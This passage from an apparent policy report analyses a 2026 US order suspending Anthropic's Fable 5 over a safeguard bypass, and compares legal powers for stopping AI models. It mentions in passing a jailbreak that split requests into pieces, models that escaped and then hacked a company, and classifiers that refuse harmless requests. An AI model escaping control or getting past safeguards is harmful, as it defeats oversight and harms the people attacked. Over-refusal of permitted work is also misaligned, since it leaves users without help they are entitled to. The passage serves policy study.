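The longer-term harm may come from stricter safeguards. Moussouris predicted that any fix would weaken Fable for defence, and Anthropic's new classifier does block more harmless programming requests. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that every American developer is now under pressure to add oversensitive filters, and that most of the organisations in greatest need of help will never qualify for Mythos. Her claim that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" is less well supported, because Anthropic says the classifier nearly always blocks it.

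The U.S. Senate letter of 3 August gives an example of the harm oversensitive filters can do. The company that OpenAI's escaped models hacked in July had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model, because American ones refused too many of its requests. The senators do not claim that the June order caused those refusals, but the order gave developers no reason to relax their filters.

### Customers and foreign staff

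Most customers probably lost little, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic kept all its other models running, including Opus 4.8. Legion LegalTech's claim of "existential" harm is therefore hard to assess, though a small company that had just rebuilt its product around Fable could have been seriously harmed.

Customers also had to plan for another shutdown. The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single model. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* also warned that global firms might have to decide which staff could use a tool by citizenship rather than by job. In a law firm with offices in several countries, two lawyers on the same case would then be unable to use the same software.

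Anthropic's foreign employees lost access just as the company was trying to repair Fable's safeguards, so the order probably slowed the repairs that officials wanted.

Anthropic itself recovered quickly. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the ban had barely changed its central forecast for the IPO, and that most of the damage disappeared once Commerce lifted the order. Anthropic priced the shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than forecast.

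### Reactions in Europe and India

The European Union had obtained access to Mythos only that month, after weeks of negotiation, according to Hindustan Times. Two days after the order, Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said Europe was an economic opportunity and "not a security risk" (China Daily, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, saw the order as another step towards making such cut-offs normal (*Dependence Day?*, 2026).

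India had even more at stake commercially, because it is the second-largest market for Anthropic's consumer service, with about 6% of worldwide use. On 25 June, when Indian users had been without Fable for almost two weeks, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, S. Krishnan, attended a summit hosted by the US State Department. He said afterwards that the Americans had given an assurance that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", according to South Asian Herald (2026).

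Krishnan later said that India could not wait for access to Mythos 5 and was testing critical government code with other models, which he considered 60–70% as capable. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) also reports that Indian companies were increasingly looking at Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Companies that switch are unlikely to return soon, because they would have to test and certify their systems again.

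Gupta also writes that Washington kept its export restrictions on Mythos 5 after Fable came back, but the Commerce Department had formally withdrawn them. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government over access for foreign partners, so it was hard to tell from India that the restrictions had been withdrawn.

The order probably strengthened existing plans. Earlier in June, the Commission had announced measures to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and India was already paying for its own models. The five senators point to a blacklisted Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the shutdown, but investors may have been reacting to the strong new models that Chinese laboratories released around that time. The evidence that foreign customers considered leaving is fairly good, but it does not show how many did.

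### The government's protection against being cut off

A week before the order, Trump had addressed the same worry for the government itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, directs defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their staff depend on. Agencies must also prevent companies from degrading or significantly changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They are to do this through contract terms or other means, and to use several suppliers. They must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

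Krikorian argues that the June order did to millions of civilians roughly what the memorandum was meant to prevent. The two do not legally conflict, because Trump's memorandum restricts what suppliers can do without limiting the government's own powers. It also covers only national security users, and a government can reasonably insist on more reliable service for soldiers than for people who use a chatbot to write letters.

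But the memorandum shows that the administration understood how much damage a sudden loss of access can do. The order apparently affected parts of the government too, since Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for federal agencies, among other organisations, on 26 June. Allied governments have the same reason to want protection, but India got only a spoken assurance.

The policy could also make a real emergency harder to handle. If a model on military systems had a dangerous flaw, its developer would need the government's approval to switch it off or change it significantly. Requiring approval is sensible if officials can answer within hours, but it becomes risky when nobody knows which official should decide.

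### Narrower measures

Officials could have started by checking whether anyone was using the bypass. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and could have searched three days of records for signs of an attack. It could then have closed the accounts responsible. The search would have been difficult because many programmers ask a model to fix their code, but even a rough answer would have improved the estimate of *p*.

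Anthropic could also have disabled only Fable's code repair. Fable already passed suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so the company could have sent every request to repair code there until it had a better filter. A filter can detect a request about code more easily than a bad intention. Programmers would have lost much of Fable's value, but everyone else could have kept using it. This would have worked badly against a universal jailbreak, which might get past the new filter too, or against someone who split a request into pieces, as Pliny did.

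Another option was to let Anthropic repair the flaw by a deadline while Fable stayed available. The security experts who signed the open letter in June asked for "appropriate time given to remediate" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). A deadline is risky if attackers already know the method. It also works only if the developer accepts that there is something to fix, and according to Sacks, Amodei did not.

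The shutdown rule can be used to compare these measures. In the table below, the expected harm is again $100 million, and all the figures are invented.

| Measure | Share of risk removed | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the model | 0.9 | $90 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| Disable code repair | 0.6 | $60 million | $15 million | $45 million |
| Repair within a week, with the model still up | 0.5 | $50 million | $2 million | $48 million |

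The shutdown passes the test but is the worst of the three choices, because its extra protection doesn't justify its extra downsides. If attackers were already using the method, the week's delay would remove much less of the risk, and the shutdown could easily be the best choice.

Anthropic has since promised to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to have a team watch for reports around the clock. Officials, who spent a Friday trying to reach the chief executive, should at least have someone to contact next time.

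The Stimson Center would rather focus on repairing vulnerable software and making computer systems harder to damage. This would reduce the harm from every model, including foreign ones that no American official can switch off. But the work is much too slow for an emergency, and the administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

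## What a lawful power to stop a model would contain

Five days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that Washington was now able and willing to stop a frontier model. It still had no clear answer on who should decide, what evidence should trigger the decision, or how the public would know it was justified. A statute could answer these questions if it settled six things:

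- Decision-maker: a minister, an independent regulator or a judge.
- Standard: how likely and how serious the harm must be.
- Evidence: what officials must have before they act, and whether anyone outside the government has checked it.
- Duration: when an order ends if nobody renews it.
- Hearing: when the developer can answer, and before whom.
- Penalty for misuse: what happens if officials use the power wrongly. Lawmakers usually say much more about companies that disobey.

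The table compares three existing powers with two bills that Congress has not passed. Anthropic circulated one bill privately until Politico reported on it on 16 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The other, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the main federal bill on frontier models.

| | US medical devices | EU AI Act, Article 93 | Italy's ChatGPT order, 2023 | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
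|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Food and Drug Administration | European Commission | Data-protection authority | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Commerce secretary |
| Standard | Reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | "Necessary and appropriate" | Apparent breach of privacy law that needs urgent action | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Present or impending risk of harm on the same scale |
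| Evidence | The agency's finding and its grounds | Company documents or the Commission's own tests | Press reports and the authority's own checks | Commerce's case to the judge; independent evaluators report dangers to Commerce | A preliminary view at first, then a written finding |
| Duration | No fixed end | No fixed end | Until the investigation ended | No limit reported | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
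| Hearing | Within 10 days after the order | At least 10 working days' notice, unless urgent | After the order | In court | Beforehand unless too urgent, with a fuller hearing afterwards |
| Penalty for misuse | The agency must cancel an unfounded order | EU courts can cancel a fine | Italian courts can annul the order | No other federal official may suspend a model | Unauthorised restrictions are unenforceable and the developer can sue |

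None of the five makes an official pay a fine or lose a job for misusing the power. At most, the order fails.

### Stopping sales first and arguing afterwards

The medical-device power is a good model for emergencies because it lets officials act before they have resolved a dispute with the company. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the company to immediately stop distributing the device and tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company can have an informal hearing within 10 days. The agency then cancels the order if the grounds were inadequate, or adds a recall with a timetable if a recall is needed.

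Under the FDA's regulations, the company can also consult the agency before the first order, and the agency must briefly state its grounds in the order. This can all be done within a day. Anthropic's calls with officials on 12 June resembled this consultation, but no written grounds or formal hearing followed.

The device statute also protects people who depend on the product. The FDA may not order a recall from hospitals if removing the device would endanger health more than leaving it there. A similar clause for AI would have required Commerce to consider the security teams using Mythos 5 before cutting them off. Commerce restored access for some of them two weeks later.

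The FDA often has reports of injuries or malfunctions to work from, whereas officials in June had to predict whether a jailbreak would lead to a first attack, which makes a "reasonable probability" much harder to estimate. The agency also seldom needs its power to order a recall, because most companies recall dangerous devices themselves. Those companies still act under some pressure, but they can look up what will happen if they refuse.

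### A European request backed by fines

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The request is effectively binding, because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can read these consequences in advance, which OpenAI could not do when it received the White House's request.

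The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any promises the developer offers binding. Anthropic's settlement with Commerce was similar, but no statute governed it. Before the Commission acts, the developer normally has at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case the Commission can act without waiting for a response, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

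The weakest part of the Commission's power is the standard for using it. Before the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, it needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk, based on an evaluation of the model. The provision on withdrawal and recall, the harshest measure, does not repeat this condition, so its test is the vaguest. Just Security has similarly complained that the act's duty to reduce risks does not specify how much reduction is enough.

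The article is law, but the Commission could not have enforced it against Fable in June because its enforcement power began only on 2 August 2026.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used a privacy law that predated ChatGPT to stop the chatbot. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored access on 28 April.

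The Garante acted as quickly as Commerce did, but it published the order and its reasons. The order also applied to people in Italy, whereas Lutnick's order depended on nationality. A company can roughly check a user's location from an internet address. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, such as a clear privacy notice and an age check, and offered to lift the restriction if OpenAI made the most urgent ones by the end of the month.

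The order still drew criticism as hasty and improvised. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called it disproportionate. The Garante's president had issued the order alone under an urgency procedure, relying partly on press reports and without hearing from OpenAI first. OpenAI then waited 12 days for a full list of conditions. The Garante had also singled out one chatbot, although other developers trained their models on similar data. A published law let the Garante act quickly, but that law was not written with chatbots in mind, so the Garante had to work out the remedy as it went along.

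The order is no longer in force. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The Garante still has the power to restrict data processing, but OpenAI now serves Europe through an Irish company, so Ireland's regulator is now its lead regulator. The Garante could act alone only in an emergency, and for no more than three months.

### From Amodei's essay to Anthropic's bill

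In the essay he published two days before the shutdown, Amodei proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if the results showed unacceptable risks. The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

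The framework published alongside Amodei's essay would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and only to developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The essay called for protection against favouritism but did not specify how long a block could last or what hearing a developer would get.

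Under Anthropic's draft bill, to suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal department or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would assess developers periodically and would have to report any imminent risk they found to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

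The draft is also narrower than the essay. It does not include automated AI research among the risks that would justify a suspension, and it would require the judge to find an imminent risk of catastrophe, whereas Amodei wrote of "unacceptable risks". An Anthropic spokesperson nonetheless told Reuters that the bill represents the June framework.

#### Whether the draft is too weak

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that journalists had noted the bill's high thresholds, and that Anthropic would be subject to it.

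The imminence requirement is hard to defend for biological weapons. If a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, it is a serious threat months before anyone tries to make one. By the time officials can show a judge that an attack is near, the attacker may already have the instructions. How serious this problem is depends on whether judges would require an imminent attack or only an existing danger.

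The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Anthropic had written in June that Congress should not override state law without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft did not set a very strong federal standard, and that such modest terms were a bad sign in an opening offer.

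Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics that the draft was discussion text for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. He promised to revise the part on state law. On suspensions, he said the aim was to let Commerce, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That sounds broader than imminent catastrophe, and the bill would be stronger if its wording matched his description.

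Requiring a judge's approval is easier to defend. A judge does not work for the president and has no customers to protect. Federal judges can also act quickly, sometimes granting temporary restraining orders within hours. The government would still need to persuade the judge with whatever evidence it had that day.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. The Foundation for American Innovation identifies the emergency power as unique to the bill.

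The power would cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework, and would apply to developers of any size. The commerce secretary could restrict a model's development, its release or its use inside the company. Restricting internal use would address dangers that arise before release, as in the Hugging Face hack.

The secretary would act in two stages:

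1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lapses after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

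Both kinds of order must describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and, if the developer could remove the danger, explain how. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must share all the information behind the order and prove that the evidence supports it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office adds that the secretary must lift an order once its conditions are met or the risk has passed.

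The bill uses "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests. The U.S. House text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. On a natural reading, the risk has to exist now, but the attack could be months away. This avoids the problem with biological weapons, but it gives the secretary more freedom to act on a guess.

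The bill also tries to replace improvised powers by barring all federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use other laws to restrict a model for other reasons. In June, Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary might do the same and claim that the limit did not apply. The limit also would not cover an official who feared a smaller harm, so that official might face fewer restrictions than one who feared a catastrophe.

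#### Prospects and rival bills

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* recorded that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but they will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

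Other members of Congress prefer different designs. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. The bill would also require companies to build the technical means to do so, which is useful because an order achieves little if the developer cannot carry it out. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has also drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

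#### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require independent audits. None of the three laws appears to give state officials the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding such obligations, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that more protective state laws would survive under Trahan's revised summary of 19 November.

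### June 2026 under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been in force when Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass on 11 June.

On the morning of 12 June, Bessent could have talked to Anthropic but could not have restricted Fable. Only Lutnick could have done that, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security, who could not have overruled him.

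That afternoon, Lutnick would have had to decide whether the bypass created a present risk of an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic would have answered that other models could find the same flaws, and the bill is unclear on whether that matters. It covers help with cyber weapons that is "not publicly available", which might exclude anything GPT-5.5 could do. But its separate exception for public information covers only information available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Lutnick could probably have made a preliminary determination either way.

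The bill sets no minimum notice period, so three phone calls and a 90-minute deadline might have been enough warning. If Lutnick thought there was no time even for that, he would have had to explain why in writing.

In the order, he would have had to describe the bypass, rather than rely on the risk of diversion, and state what Anthropic must do to get Fable back. He would not have needed to mention nationality. He could have suspended Fable for everyone, or suspended only its code repair, and left Anthropic's foreign engineers free to work on the fix.

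Congress would have received a copy of the provisional order by 15 June. If Anthropic had applied that day for a hearing and an end to the order, Lutnick would have had until 29 June to decide whether to lift it and until 15 July to rule after the hearing. In the meantime, no court could have reviewed the order except on constitutional grounds.

At the end of June, once the new classifier blocked Amazon's method, Lutnick would have had to lift the order if the risk was gone. He could not lawfully have kept Fable offline to get computing power for government testing or early access to future models.

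Fable might therefore have been offline for about as long as it actually was. Anthropic would have known from the first evening what it had to fix, and officials would have had less bargaining power. The public might have learned little more, because the secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones. Customers such as Legion LegalTech would have had no right to a hearing, because the bill gives that right only to the developer.

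### June 2026 under Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, Fable would have stayed available on the evening of 12 June unless Anthropic withdrew it or a judge acted that day. Bessent and the White House could still have called Amodei, but neither they nor Lutnick could have suspended the model.

Commerce would first have had to establish that the bypass posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. If it needed an independent evaluator's assessment, as Cimino's description suggests, someone would have had to test Amazon's method on much harder hacking tasks. Nobody has published results from such a test. The testing might have taken several days, though an evaluator who already knew Fable could have worked faster.

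Commerce would then have taken its case to the judge. Anthropic could have submitted its comparison with weaker models and called specialists such as Katie Moussouris to testify. On the evidence now public, the government would probably have lost. Classified NSA findings might have changed the result if they showed that the method gave access to Mythos's hacking abilities.

If the judge had refused, Anthropic would probably have repaired Fable while customers went on using it. That would have been a good outcome if Anthropic was right about the bypass. If officials were right, anyone who knew the method would have had access to a dangerous tool until the repair was ready. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act before proving the case, which puts the risk of error on the developer and its customers, while Anthropic's draft puts it on potential victims. A bill could compromise by letting the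 secretary stop a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval after that.

### Whether any such power invites abuse

A president who dislikes a company could punish it with a lawful power to stop models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will, would both issue the order and decide the appeal against it at the hearing. Officials could also threaten an order by telephone without ever issuing one, and developers would have good reason to take the threat seriously.

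But officials did most of this in June without such a statute. If Congress creates no new power, they will still have the old ones, which have fewer limits. The FRONTIER Act would at least require the secretary to give reasons and prove the case, and would bar successive provisional orders on the same facts. Its ban on using other laws would probably do more to prevent abuse than any of these limits, so the gaps in that ban matter a great deal.

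Aviation, to which Amodei compares AI, has a quick outside review of emergency orders. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's certificate, citing an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is one. The board must answer within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the suspension is put on hold. An AI statute could copy this, although Congress would have to find reviewers who have enough technical knowledge and do not depend on the developers or the commerce secretary. The statute could also make the government compensate a developer for an order that had no reasonable basis. This would penalize misuse, but it might make officials hesitate in a real emergency.

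Companies could also abuse the power by lobbying for standards that their smaller competitors cannot meet. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to makers of new medicines designing an approval process so expensive that cheaper copies never reach the market. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted such accusations on the day Amodei's essay appeared. The size thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exempt most start-ups, but they would be less help to a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up or a developer that wants to publish its model's weights.

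### Published weights

No order can recall a model once other people have copied its weights. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but probably not an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model. The Garante ran into this limit in January 2025, when it restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek's use of Italians' data. The order applied to DeepSeek's own service, but the company had already published the weights of its latest model, so anyone could run it without sending DeepSeek any data.

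A government can therefore control a model's weights only before they are published. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could forbid a developer to release the weights but let it keep offering the model as a service. Just Security similarly argues for a power to pause a model before release. It notes that critics of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, thought that requiring developers to be able to shut models down would discourage them from publishing weights at all. A power that ends at publication avoids that problem, but officials would have to recognise the danger before then.

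American officials would have little hold over a foreign developer such as Z.ai, which can publish without their permission. Just Security suggests using the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies make, as leverage and licensing the largest training runs. This might slow the next dangerous model, but it would not affect weights already in circulation. The best remedy for those is to warn people, as the FDA does for devices already in patients' homes, which its device power does not let it recall from individuals. For a hacking model, that means telling the owners of vulnerable software which flaws the model can find and helping them fix those flaws before attackers exploit them.
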